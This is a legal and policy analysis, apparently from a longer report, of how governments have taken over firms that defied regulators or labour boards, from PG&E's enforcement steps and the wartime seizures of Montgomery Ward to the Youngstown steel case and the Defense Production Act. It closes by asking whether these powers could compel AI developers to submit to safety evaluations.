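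Most of these statutes give the state a single takeover power and let it decide when to use it. California took a more gradual approach with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an electricity and gas company that went into bankruptcy in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* reports that the commission approved the company's plan for leaving bankruptcy in May 2020 on condition that it accept a new six-step enforcement process. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out what triggers each step, what happens during it and how PG&E exits it.

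Step 1 requires extra reporting. PG&E enters it if, for example, it has no approved wildfire plan, seriously neglects its reporting duties or makes too little progress on safety targets. It then has 20 days to submit a corrective action plan with dates. The commission or its executive director must approve the plan, and staff check whether PG&E follows it.

If PG&E fails to meet the terms of that plan, the commission can move it to Step 2, which brings more inspections, audits of safety spending and a requirement that the company's chief risk officer appear before the commission every quarter. The commission can also move PG&E directly to Step 2 after an accident that destroys at least 1,000 homes or commercial buildings, if the company appears to have broken the commission's rules or managed its system imprudently.

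Step 3 brings in an independent monitor. The monitor can hire outside experts and works with senior managers on a new plan. PG&E may ask for changes to the plan but must otherwise carry it out as the monitor approved it.

In Step 4, PG&E must hire a chief restructuring officer from a third party's list of candidates. The officer has all the authority that California company law lets a board delegate to an officer, and is fully responsible for directing PG&E to carry out the plan. The commission can go directly to this step if it finds, through a formal proceeding, that repeated violations, gross negligence or a serious breach of the law together threaten public health and safety. Shareholders still own the company and the board remains in place, but the board can no longer freely choose who runs the repair work.

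Step 5 is receivership, which applies only if PG&E has failed to carry out its Step 4 plan in time. The commission then asks the superior court to appoint a receiver to run the business in the public interest. The receiver may not sell the business, its assets or its stock. If PG&E corrects the problem and stays in material compliance with its safety targets for 18 months, the commission may ask the court to end the receivership.

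The last step is a review of PG&E's licence, after which the commission may attach conditions to it or revoke it. The review can follow if the receiver decides, after at least nine months, that staying on will not restore safe and reliable service. It can also follow if 18 months pass without a solution, or if the court refuses to appoint a receiver.

The commission's document made the receivership subject to state law, and the legislature passed that law a month later. Section 1825 of the Public Utilities Code now lets the commission ask for a receiver under this process. The same 2020 Act allows the governor to set up Golden State Energy, a non-profit company. If the commission decides that PG&E's licence should be revoked, Golden State Energy can go to court to buy the business compulsorily, and it can take possession once it has deposited the court's estimate of the probable compensation.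 Having a replacement owner makes the threat of revocation more credible, although the state might still be unwilling to pay the price.

PG&E has gone no further than Step 1. In November 2020 the commission's president, Marybel Batjer, wrote to PG&E's interim chief executive that staff would examine whether the company belonged in the process (Batjer, 2020). On 15 April 2021 the commission placed PG&E in Step 1 because it had not given enough priority to clearing vegetation around its highest-risk power lines. Before that decision, the trade news site Utility Dive reported that PG&E's new chief executive, Patricia Poppe, had said of the prospect, "frankly, we welcome it". In August 2021 Batjer wrote again about whether to move the company to a higher step, but the commission did not do so. It removed PG&E from the process on 1 December 2022 because the company had completed the required corrections.

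This is a modest success, since PG&E did the work and the state never needed its stronger powers. But the case shows little about how the steps would work against a firm that refused, because PG&E's fault was poor performance. It submitted a plan, reported on it every 90 days and never openly defied the commission.

PG&E spent more than 19 months in Step 1 alone. A company that kept refusing and spent that long in each of four steps could delay a request for a receiver by more than six years. The commission can start at a higher step if the facts fit that step's trigger, and repeated violations that threaten public safety could put a company straight into Step 4. Even then, the company would have to miss the deadlines in one more plan before the commission could go to court. The commission would not have to prove that the company meant to disobey, only that it failed to carry out the plan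 in time. A company that tried and fell behind could therefore also end up with a receiver.

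## Plants seized in the world wars after employers refused labour awards

PG&E never openly defied its commission, but several American employers defied government labour boards during the two world wars. The government had set up a board in each war to settle disputes between employers and unions, because strikes could leave soldiers short of weapons. Most employers accepted the boards' decisions. The boards had no power to compel the few that refused, so the president seized their businesses.

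### Western Union and Smith & Wesson, 1918

President Woodrow Wilson created the first National War Labor Board in April 1918. Employers and unions each had five members, and two joint chairmen, former president William Howard Taft and the lawyer Frank Walsh, represented the public. The Board worked from principles both sides had agreed to, which banned strikes and lockouts during the war, allowed workers to organise and bargain as a group, and barred employers from dismissing them for joining a union.

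According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official history, *National War Labor Board* (1922), the Board had no legal authority to enforce its decisions. If both sides had submitted a dispute, either could sue the other for breach of contract, but only 199 of the Board's 1,276 cases came that way. In the rest, one side had complained about the other, and the Board depended on public opinion, the president's influence and the powers of the War and Navy Departments.

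Western Union was dismissing telegraph workers who joined a union, and the Board recommended that it stop. The company refused, then refused again after Wilson publicly asked it to comply. When the telegraph workers threatened to strike, the government took over the lines.

The President's legal power to seize the telegraph companies came from a joint resolution that Congress passed on 16 July 1918. The resolution, quoted in a proclamation by the President of the United States (1918), let him take possession of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system whenever he thought national security or defence required it. He did not have to find that a company had disobeyed anyone. On 22 July he took over every telegraph and telephone system in the country, including those of companies that had not refused any decision.

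Western Union's refusal was therefore legally irrelevant, and it may not have been the only motive for the takeover. Calls for federal control began before the Board ruled, and a University of Washington history of a telegraph lockout in Seattle describes one campaigner urging it in early May. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*, a blog post, argues that no specific wartime need clearly justified the action. The official history links the refusal directly to the takeover, so the refusal probably did prompt Wilson to act, but it does not explain why he also took the telephones.

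The takeover also relieved the company of some liability. In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Poston* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Western Union was not liable for negligent delay in delivering a message while the Postmaster General was running its system. The workers' gains are less clear. *Whither Industrial Democracy?* (2014), an article on the telegraphers' union, finds that the union's experience does not fit general histories of wartime labour. It argues that federal intervention helped unions grow during the war but also led directly to the anti-union policies of many employers in the 1920s.

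Smith & Wesson made revolvers for the Army. On 21 August 1918 the Board called on the company to stop using restrictive individual contracts, to reinstate dismissed workers with back pay, and to let employees elect committees to negotiate with managers. A Board examiner would supervise the elections in a public building near the factory. The company would not have had to recognise a union.

By 30 August Smith & Wesson had formally refused. According to the newspaper report *Smith & Wesson Enter a Protest*, the company told the Secretary of War that it had been unusually free of labour trouble and saw no reason to abandon its own methods for a "fantastic" one. It told the Board that the plan would cause arguments, damage morale and reduce production.

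The War Department took over the factory about two weeks later. The National Defense Act of 1916 already allowed a president to seize an arms factory that would not fill government orders in wartime. That power concerned the supply of weapons, not labour awards, so in a letter of 13 September Wilson said the takeover was meant to keep production going and prevent industrial disturbance. But he introduced the takeover by saying that the company had rejected the Board's mediation.

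American Rifleman's *A Look Back At The Smith & Wesson Model 1917* instead places the takeover directly after the company's failure to make enough revolvers. The shortfall and the refused award may both have mattered. Wilson's letter is better evidence of why he agreed to the takeover, because he wrote it at the time and called the seizure a drastic remedy for "recalcitrant employers".

Wilson was writing to machinists in Bridgeport, Connecticut, who had also refused a decision. They were striking against an award that, he said, more than 90% of the workers it covered had accepted. He could not use seizure against workers, so he threatened to bar the strikers from local war work for a year and to have draft boards reject any claim that their jobs exempted them from military service. The machinists voted to return. When the manufacturers refused to take them back, Wilson insisted that the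 companies do so.

The official history reports little resistance to the Board after these cases. But that period was short, because the war ended eight weeks after Wilson's last letter, and from 5 December the Board accepted new disputes only if both sides submitted them.

### The bargain after Pearl Harbor

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National Defense Mediation Board in March 1941, when the United States was still at peace. The board could hear disputes and make recommendations. It recommended that Federal Shipbuilding, which was building warships at its yard in Kearny, New Jersey, accept "maintenance of membership", under which union members had to stay in the union until the contract ended. The company refused, its workers went on strike, and the Navy took over the yard in August 1941. The company got it back in January 1942.

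Ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt brought together twelve representatives of industry and twelve of labour. They agreed unanimously that there would be no strikes or lockouts during the war, that all disputes would be settled peacefully, and that a new board would handle them. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the second National War Labor Board, with four members each from employers, unions and the public.

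In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, described the exchange as the workers' agreement not to strike and the employers' agreement to accept the Board's rulings. The Board also limited wage rises to slow inflation, at a time when the Army's demand for men was making labour scarce and would otherwise have pushed pay up quickly. An employer who ignored the Board's rulings could therefore still benefit from capped wages and a workforce that had promised not to strike.

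A case usually began when the Secretary of Labor certified a dispute to the Board. The Board held a hearing and issued an order. If a party did not comply, the Board could hold another hearing, confirm the order and set a deadline. If the party still did not comply, the Board could refer the case to the president. In August 1942 the Army took over the S.A. Woods Machine Company in South Boston because it had rejected an order that included maintenance of membership.

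Between January 1942 and October 1944 the Board and its branches handled about 362,000 cases and sent 31 to the president, or roughly one in 11,700. This ratio overstates the Board's success at settling disputes. The total includes voluntary wage cases, in which there may have been no resistance, so the share of real disputes that reached the president must have been higher.

### Orders that were only advice

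The Board's decisions were called orders but were legally only advice. Congress strengthened the Board in June 1943, after a coal strike, by passing the War Labor Disputes Act (the Smith-Connally Act). The Act allowed the Board to summon parties, to hold a hearing even if one of them stayed away, and to "decide the dispute" by order, but it provided no means of enforcing the order.

When trucking employers challenged a Board order in court, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Board's action was "at most, advisory". Nobody could bring proceedings against the employers based on the order, and there was nothing for the court to overturn. Aldermere has 42 days to challenge the filter order in the High Court. An American employer in 1944 had no equivalent right, yet could lose control of its business after ignoring the Board.

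The government used seizure to enforce the Board's orders, although Congress had not written the power for that purpose and section 3 of the Act did not mention disobedience to the Board. Section 3 required the president to find that a strike or other labour disturbance was interrupting work at a plant, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that taking possession was necessary to keep the plant running. The plant also had to be "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful in the war.

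An employer could therefore defy every order without giving the president grounds under section 3, as long as its workers stayed on the job. Unions had promised not to strike, but a strike was the most obvious way to trigger the power against an employer that had broken its side of the bargain. An employer that obeyed could still lose its plant if its workers struck against an award.

### Montgomery Ward, April 1944

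Montgomery Ward, the mail-order company run by Sewell Avery, tested the government's power to seize firms that refused labour awards. It had about 70,000 employees, more than 600 shops and 30 million customers, and sold goods ranging from tractors to children's clothes. It had filed 35,466 applications for priority access to scarce goods, telling the government that the war effort required them.

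After Avery gave way to Roosevelt's personal order in 1942, Ward signed a one-year contract with the union at its Chicago operations. When the contract ran out in December 1943, the company refused to renew it, saying the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board ordered Ward to extend the contract for a month while it checked this, but Ward refused.

On 12 April 1944 the union went on strike, with about 5,500 workers taking part. Other unions in Chicago's war plants voted to support the strikers, and some of their members refused to deliver to Ward. On 23 April Roosevelt sent telegrams telling both sides to obey the Board's order until the workers could vote on the union. The union's members went back to work, but Ward still refused, and on 25 April Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over Ward's Chicago mail-order house, shop and warehouse.

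*Executive Order 9438* (Roosevelt, 1944) directed the Secretary of Commerce to run the seized Montgomery Ward facilities on the terms of the War Labor Board's January and April orders. The Secretary could also exercise the company's contractual rights and call on the Army for help. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had pleaded with Roosevelt to keep soldiers out of it, complaining that a great army should not be selling women's underwear. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) recounts how the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his office on 27 April, and Attorney General Francis Biddle had two soldiers carry him out of the building. A photograph of the scene appeared on front pages across the country.

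The government gave the business back less than two weeks later. A Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate, and Roosevelt faced an election that year. The takeover had also achieved little, because Avery could still manage most of the company by telephone.

Roosevelt's order made it easy to return the business early. The Secretary had to end his control within 60 days of deciding that the business was running as efficiently as it had before the interruption. The order did not require Ward to accept the Board's decisions before getting the business back. Since the strikers had gone back to work before the soldiers arrived, the Secretary could have found almost at once that the efficiency condition was met.

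The union won a substantial majority in the Chicago workers' vote on 9 May. That undermined Ward's stated reason for refusing to renew the contract, though it could not prove that the company had been wrong the previous December. The Board ordered Ward to continue the old contract. Ward now objected to its terms, including outside arbitration of workers' grievances, the use of seniority in deciding whom to dismiss, and the protection of union membership. Ward and the union reached no new agreement.

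### Seven disputes and a second seizure

Ward was also refusing orders outside Chicago. In Portland, Oregon, the Board's regional office had ordered a minimum wage of 49 cents an hour, and the Board had rejected Ward's appeal. In Denver the company had ignored a wage order since August 1943. It had also refused orders in St. Paul, in San Rafael, California, in Jamaica, New York, and at stores in the Detroit area. The Board held more hearings in December 1944. Ward did not appear at those for Portland and San Rafael, and it missed the Board's 18 December deadlines in both cases.

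On 9 December workers in Detroit went on strike over Ward's refusals. There was some violence, and 200 local unions promised support in a city full of war factories. The Board's chairman, William Davis, later gave the court a broader reason to act, saying that the wartime system for settling disputes could not survive "successful repudiation" by a company as large as Ward. The fear was that if Ward faced no consequences, other employers would copy it and their unions would see no reason to keep the no-strike promise.

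On 27 December Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of War to take over the Ward's operations involved in the seven disputes. The next day the Army moved in at most of the sites, and the government sued Ward and sixteen of its officers, asking a federal court to declare the seizure lawful and forbid them to interfere. The government had started a similar case in April but dropped it when it returned the business, so no judge had yet ruled on whether section 3 covered a shop.

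### What counts as "production"?

The law was awkward to use against a retailer, because the government had to show that a business selling goods made by other firms was equipped for "production". Ward did own three factories, and since May the government had been running one of them, the Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois, which made parts for military aircraft. But the December order covered none of the factories.

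On 27 January 1945, in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, Judge Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled that distribution was not production under section 3 of the Act. He could find no dictionary that defined production to include distribution, and he thought the section's wording too clear to need a definition. He also found nothing in the Act's legislative history to suggest that Congress had meant to cover shops.

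The government also argued that the president could seize Ward under his constitutional powers as commander in chief. Biddle had written in April that in wartime a president could take reasonable steps to prevent labour disturbances that seriously threatened the conduct of the war. Sullivan disagreed. He wrote that a president might take property in a theatre of war, or when a danger was too immediate to wait for Congress, but Ward's shops were far from the fighting and, as far as he knew, the armed forces had adequate supplies. Sullivan said he reached his decision reluctantly. He urged employers and unions to follow the Board's recommendations, but said that only Congress could compel them to.

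Sullivan suspended his judgment while the government appealed, so the Army kept running the shops even though he had ruled that it had no right to hold them.

The Seventh Circuit reversed him by two votes to one. The majority relied on the earlier Fair Labor Standards Act, which counts goods as "produced" if workers "handled" them or worked on them in any other manner. Both laws dealt with relations between employers and workers, so the majority gave the word the same meaning in each. They also thought it inconsistent for Ward to obtain scarce goods by stressing their importance to the war, then deny that it was engaged in production. Because they found the seizure lawful under the later Act, they did not decide whether the president could have acted without it.

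The third judge, Sparks, adopted Sullivan's opinion as his own. The four judges who ruled on the seizure were therefore evenly split on whether it was lawful.

Sullivan's reading of the wording was more convincing. The earlier Act used its broad definition to decide which workers were entitled to a minimum wage, and it does not follow that Congress wanted the same breadth in a power to seize private property. The majority was also willing to say that children collecting waste paper were engaged in production, and on that view it is hard to think of a business the president could not have seized. Its stronger argument was the practical one that a strike at Ward could spread to the factories whose workers supported it, which the statute was meant to prevent.

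Neither reading became settled law. The government returned Ward's properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, the day before it filed its response to the company's appeal to the Supreme Court. On 5 November the Court agreed to hear the case, but only to set aside the appeals court's judgment and have the suit dismissed, because the seizure had ended. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won there on the statute. Biddle's constitutional argument was still undecided in 1952, when Truman's lawyers copied much of it to defend the seizure of the steel mills.

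### What the Army could impose

The December order required the Secretary of War to keep the existing terms of employment and to observe the Board's orders while he ran the plants. The Army therefore had a duty, for almost ten months, to apply the wages and conditions that Ward had refused. It could replace managers who would not cooperate, and it dismissed the manager of the Royal Oak store in Michigan when he refused to stay on under Army control. The Act also set penalties for interfering with a plant in government hands, so Ward's managers could be punished for obstructing the Army, although they had faced no penalty for ignoring the Board.

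The Army controlled only part of Ward's. Roosevelt's order listed labour disturbances involving nearly 12,000 workers, about one in six of the company's employees. Avery kept control of the rest, including hundreds of shops. The Board had not ruled on most of those shops, so the Army had no decision to apply there.

The Army also could not make Ward agree to anything. The Board wanted the company to bargain with the union and send grievances to an arbitrator. The Army could follow those rules while it ran the plants, but it could not sign a contract that expressed the company's consent. The order bound the Secretary of War, and only "during his operation" of the plants.

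As a result, the union could not legally enforce its terms once the Army left. The Board's orders were still only advisory, the president's order no longer applied, and the one judgment in the government's favour no longer stood. Ward was free to decide whether to keep paying the Board's wages after 18 October 1945, and the court records end too early to show what it did. Its conduct after the first seizure suggests it may not have kept paying them. The Commerce Department had been told to run the Chicago business on the Board's terms, but Avery refused them again as soon as he had the business back.

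### Separating refusals from strikes

The total of more than four dozen wartime seizures includes both employers' refusals and strikes. *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967) lists 71 presidential seizures and has an appendix on the enforcement of contested rulings in 49 of them. That is the closest published count of employers' refusals, but the 49 cases can't all be treated as refusals by employers because unions also contested rulings, as the Bridgeport machinists had.

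One way to sort the cases is by whether the government would still have had a reason to step in if every worker had been at work. At Montgomery Ward in April 1944 it plainly would have, because the strikers had returned and only the company was still refusing to comply. Smith & Wesson also belongs in this group on Wilson's account. He did not mention a strike there, although he gave preventing industrial disturbance as one of his purposes.

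Some other seizures involved both a refusal and a strike. At Federal Shipbuilding the company refused first and its workers then walked out, so the Navy had to end a strike as well as enforce a recommendation. The December seizure of Ward was similar in Detroit, where about 1,800 people were on strike. Roosevelt's order did not identify a strike in the other cities and relied partly on "threatened" interruptions, although section 3 required him to find that an interruption already existed. The appeals court said little about the difference. If it had read the Act strictly, the president might have been able to take the Detroit shops but not those in Denver or Portland, where Ward's refusal was just as clear.

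In 1943 Roosevelt seized the bituminous coal mines because the miners were on strike. In a seizure like that, the owner may have accepted every ruling and want the mine open, so the official in charge has to win over the workers. At Ward the workers already wanted the Board's terms, and the official had to keep the business running against the wishes of the man who normally ran it.

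## Who can order a takeover: the 1952 steel case and the statutes that remain

The Montgomery Ward case left open whether a president may seize a firm without a statute. The question arose again in 1952, when President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills and the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Court ruled against him, six to three. The steel companies had rejected an outside body's proposals, as Ward had, but doing so broke no law.

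### What the steel companies turned down

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers could not agree on new contracts, and the union gave notice that it would strike on 31 December. Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed the strike. The Board reported on 20 March 1952. The union accepted its recommendations, the companies rejected them, and the union called a new strike for 9 April. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of the mills.

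Little changed inside the companies. Sawyer told their presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. But the order let Sawyer set wages and conditions, so the government could impose terms that the companies had rejected. Justice William Douglas, who voted against Truman, wrote that the president was using seizure "to effect a wage increase".

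The Board could only recommend those terms unless both sides had agreed in advance to accept its ruling, according to the opinions reproduced by FindLaw (2024). The War Labor Board's orders had also been advisory, but they had been backed by the president's wartime power to seize plants, which ended in 1946. The steel companies had therefore not refused a binding decision, and the case did not settle what a president may do when a firm does refuse one.

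The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 gave the president another way to deal with the strike. He could appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to halt the strike for 80 days. If the dispute was still unsettled, he had to report to Congress, which could pass a special law. The House of Representatives had considered adding a power to seize plants but rejected it by more than three to one.

The government argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had already delayed the strike for 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley would have allowed. Justice Tom Clark found this "somewhat hyperbolic" and pointed out that neither procedure ended in seizure.

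### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of any seizure statute. It relied partly on Truman's position as commander in chief, as Attorney General Biddle had done in the Ward case. Black replied that this position did not let a president take private property to stop labour disputes from halting production, and that such decisions belonged to Congress.

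Chief Justice Fred Vinson, for the three dissenters, thought Truman could keep the mills running until Congress acted. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that a stoppage would immediately and seriously cut weapons production. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress had done nothing. This is the best argument for letting a president act first, because a legislature may take weeks to respond to an emergency that does its damage in days. Its weakness in 1952 was that Congress had considered a general power of seizure five years earlier and decided against it.

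Truman's lawyers also cited the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". This argument would have been stronger if the companies had been defying a binding order, since the president would have been enforcing the law against firms that were breaking it, but it probably still would not have been enough. Justice Felix Frankfurter quoted an earlier opinion that the duty "does not go beyond the laws", and laws usually specify their own penalties. Douglas addressed the issue more directly. He accepted that an industry might become so lawless that seizure was the only practical solution, but he said that Congress must decide whether to make seizure a sanction, just as it decides on fines and prison. On that reasoning, a binding order obliges the firm to comply, but the president still needs a statute that authorizes takeover if the firm disobeys.

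The ruling left presidents some room to act in emergencies. Clark agreed with the result only because Congress had laid down procedures that Truman had not followed. Where Congress had laid down none, he thought a president could act if the situation was grave enough. Four justices, Clark and the three dissenters, therefore accepted some emergency power without a statute.

### Jackson's three categories

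Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority, and his separate opinion has since influenced the courts more than Black's. As Roosevelt's attorney general, he had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in June 1941. He distinguished that case from the steel seizure and said he would not let "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done on the same subject, and he described three situations.

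*Congress has authorised the action.* The president's authority is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him. Suppose Aldermere were an American company, and Congress had passed a law allowing the president to take over any water company that wilfully defied a final safety order. If he used that law, the courts would presume the takeover was lawful. Aldermere could still argue that the order was not final, that the company had been unable to comply, or that the law was unconstitutional, but it would have the harder case to make.

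When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. Aldermere might fall into this zone if Congress had let a regulator issue safety orders but provided no way to enforce them. A president who took over the works during an outbreak of disease would then have a chance in court, but a much smaller one if the takeover came before anyone fell ill.

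*Congress has explicitly or implicitly ruled the action out.* The president can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away. If Congress had set a fine for defying safety orders and had voted down a proposal for takeovers, a president who seized Aldermere would almost certainly lose in court.

Jackson put the steel seizure in this last situation, although no statute explicitly barred the president from seizing a steel mill. He reasoned that Congress had covered the seizure of private property with three sets of rules, and that Truman had followed none of them. Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 in which Congress had authorised seizures, always with limits. A president therefore cannot assume that he is in the twilight zone merely because no law mentions the kind of firm he wants to take over. The firm can argue that Congress has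 authorised other seizures and chose not to authorise this one.

The categories apply only to presidents. A regulator has no constitutional powers of its own, so it cannot take over a firm unless a statute authorizes it, even in an emergency.

### Section 18 of the Selective Service Act

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the laws that Truman ignored, is still in force as section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*. The president must first decide that national security requires prompt delivery of certain articles or materials. Congress must have authorised the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions other agencies have since inherited. An agency then places an order with a firm that can produce them and tells the firm that the order comes under this section.

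The firm must give the order whatever priority the president sets and fill it on time. If it "refuses or fails" to do so, or to supply the right kind, quality or quantity, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency run it to produce what the government requires. The section does not require a hearing or a judge's approval beforehand. The government must pay fair rent for the plant. Anyone who wilfully disobeys the order commits a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

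Section 18 covers a firm that refuses "or fails" to fill an order, whereas the corresponding laws of 1916 and 1940, as Clark noted, covered only producers that "refused". A firm that tries but is unable to fill an order can therefore lose its plant under section 18, although its managers would not be guilty of a crime.

Clark thought the government could have used this law against the steel companies. It could have ordered the steel the armed forces needed, delivered directly to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions. The orders would not have had to take up a mill's whole capacity. If a strike had then stopped production, the companies would have failed to deliver. The method could be quick. In September 1918 the Army served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day.

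In 1973, Congress required that before placing an order worth more than $25 million, the government notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either House could reject the order. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one House cannot veto executive action by itself, so the power to reject orders is probably invalid, but the notice and waiting requirements may still apply.

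A related power, in section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, is available only in wartime or when war is imminent. It applies when the owner of a plant "refuses" a military order, and it covers plants that make arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or that could readily switch to making them.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, after the Korean War began. Its priorities power lets the president require a firm to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and perform them before work for its other customers. The priorities power does not cover employment contracts. The president can also direct how firms share out scarce materials, services and facilities. A firm that wilfully disobeys can be prosecuted, and the government can ask a court to order it to comply. The Act no longer lets the government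 take possession of the business.

The Defense Production Act once came closer to authorizing a takeover. Title II let the president requisition equipment and materials if the need was urgent and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. He could also acquire land and buildings, or use them temporarily, through condemnation, a court process in which the government takes property and pays for it. Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953.

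| Power | What allows the government to act | Can it take possession? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, Selective Service Act | A firm refuses or fails to fill a military order | Yes | In force |
| Section 4882, Title 10 | A firm refuses a military order in wartime or when war is imminent | Yes | In force |
| Defense Production Act, priorities | The president considers a contract necessary for national defence | No | Temporary, and Congress must keep renewing it |
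| Defense Production Act, Title II | The government needed property for national defence | Yes | Lapsed in 1953 |

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire, and the priorities power is not among them. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, and then only to 30 January 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren announced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025) that the annual defence bill included a renewal. But in February the Congressional Research Service (2026) was still comparing a renewal of five or six years with another "stopgap", which suggests the defence bill had not settled the matter.

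A House committee approved a longer-term bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes changes that include a wider definition of national defence, with more emphasis on public health emergencies. On 2 September, President Trump signed a temporary funding law that also extended various expiring powers to 11 December. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) does not say whether the Defense Production Act was one of them, so 11 December is only the likely expiry date for the priorities power. As of 30 November, Congress had not agreed on a further extension, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

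The administration was treating the Act as current that autumn. On 22 October, Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence so that the government could offer the industry financial incentives (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The declaration used the Act's spending powers, which do not force a firm to do anything.

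### Could these laws reach a refused safety evaluation?

All of these powers are meant to get the government goods or services it needs. A firm that refuses a safety evaluation is instead withholding an outsider's chance to find out whether its product is dangerous. An AI developer that turned away an evaluator would not have refused a military order under section 18 or a priority contract under the Defense Production Act.

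The government might try to write an evaluation's requirements into an order. If an Army base bought its water from an American Aldermere, the Army could order water free of cryptosporidium under section 18, which covers the "kind or quality" of what the firm supplies. If Aldermere still had no filter, it would fail to fill the order, and the president could take over the works. The government could likewise order an AI model for the armed forces and require it to pass certain tests. It could keep the order below $25 million to avoid the 60-day wait.

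In his 1918 letter, Wilson gave Smith & Wesson's rejection of a labour award as the reason for seizing the company. But the Army records that Clark cited show that the company had received a compulsory order for goods a week earlier and had not delivered. Frankfurter added that the officers who took the factory believed they were acting under a statute. The supply order therefore seems to have provided the legal grounds for a seizure that Wilson wanted at least partly because the company had rejected the award.

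The method fails if a firm can fill the government's order without changing what it supplies to everyone else. Aldermere could fit a small filter on the pipe to the base, fill the Army's order, and leave the town's water as it was. An AI developer could give the armed forces a model that had passed every test and release a different one to the public unexamined. Once a firm has filled the order, section 18 gives the president no ground for a takeover, even if the firm still refuses the evaluation. And if he did take possession, he could run the plant only to produce what the government required, which would not obviously include testing products meant for other customers.

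The Defense Production Act is worded more broadly. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* notes that Congress has extended it to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. In 2026 the federal government threatened to use it against the AI developer Anthropic. A president could argue that testing whether a model helps people build weapons is part of national defence, and require the developer to accept a priority contract for the tests. The Act also lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises when he needs information to administer it. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

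That argument might be enough to obtain information. Requiring a company to report its own tests is a smaller step than requiring it to let outsiders run theirs, but a court could accept both if the link to defence was clear. But the argument would not lead to a takeover. A developer that refused the contract or the inspection would face prosecution or a court order, and the president has had no power under the Act to requisition its property since 1953.

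Courts may also be reluctant to read old laws so broadly. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that federal agencies would need new legislation from Congress to restrict the development or release of AI models. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. They were writing about licensing rather than takeovers, but running a leading AI company would be at least as large a claim of power. They allow that emergency legislation might permit restrictions in a true emergency.

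Judges sometimes stretch a seizure law in wartime, as the appeals court did in the Ward case. A president might find a similarly sympathetic court if a model had just helped someone carry out an attack. But the statute in the Ward case already let the president take possession of plants, and the judges only had to decide whether shops counted as plants. A court asked to uphold a takeover under the Defense Production Act would have to read the power to take possession into the Act.

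Critics of the Defense Production Act would object even to the more modest uses. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. If the same definition also justified compulsory testing, a president could use it against a company he disliked as easily as against a dangerous one. A dedicated statute could limit that risk by specifying who may order an evaluation and what counts as refusing it. Federal banking law already does this in one line, which makes refusal to submit records to an examiner a ground for appointing a conservator.

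## Forms of control, from a single act to running the whole firm

A law that allows a takeover must also specify how much control the state gets. An official may do one thing the firm should have done and then leave, or may receive every power that the directors and shareholders had. The table lists the forms of control from lightest to heaviest.

| Law | Who steps in | What they control | What the old managers do | Time limit |
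|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, critical infrastructure | A government cyber agency | Specified acts on the firm's computers | Run everything else | 20 days for each authorisation |
| Britain, steel | A minister | Equipment named in a notice | Follow his directions | None |
| EU, banks | A temporary administrator chosen by the supervisor | Some or all of the board's powers | Work beside the administrator or stand aside | One year, with exceptional renewals |
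| Italy, companies liable for crimes | A commissioner chosen by a judge | The activity the judge would otherwise have banned | Whatever the judge leaves to them | As long as the ban would have lasted |
| Brazil, public concessions | An "intervenor" named by decree | The running of the service | Hand over the service | Set by the decree |
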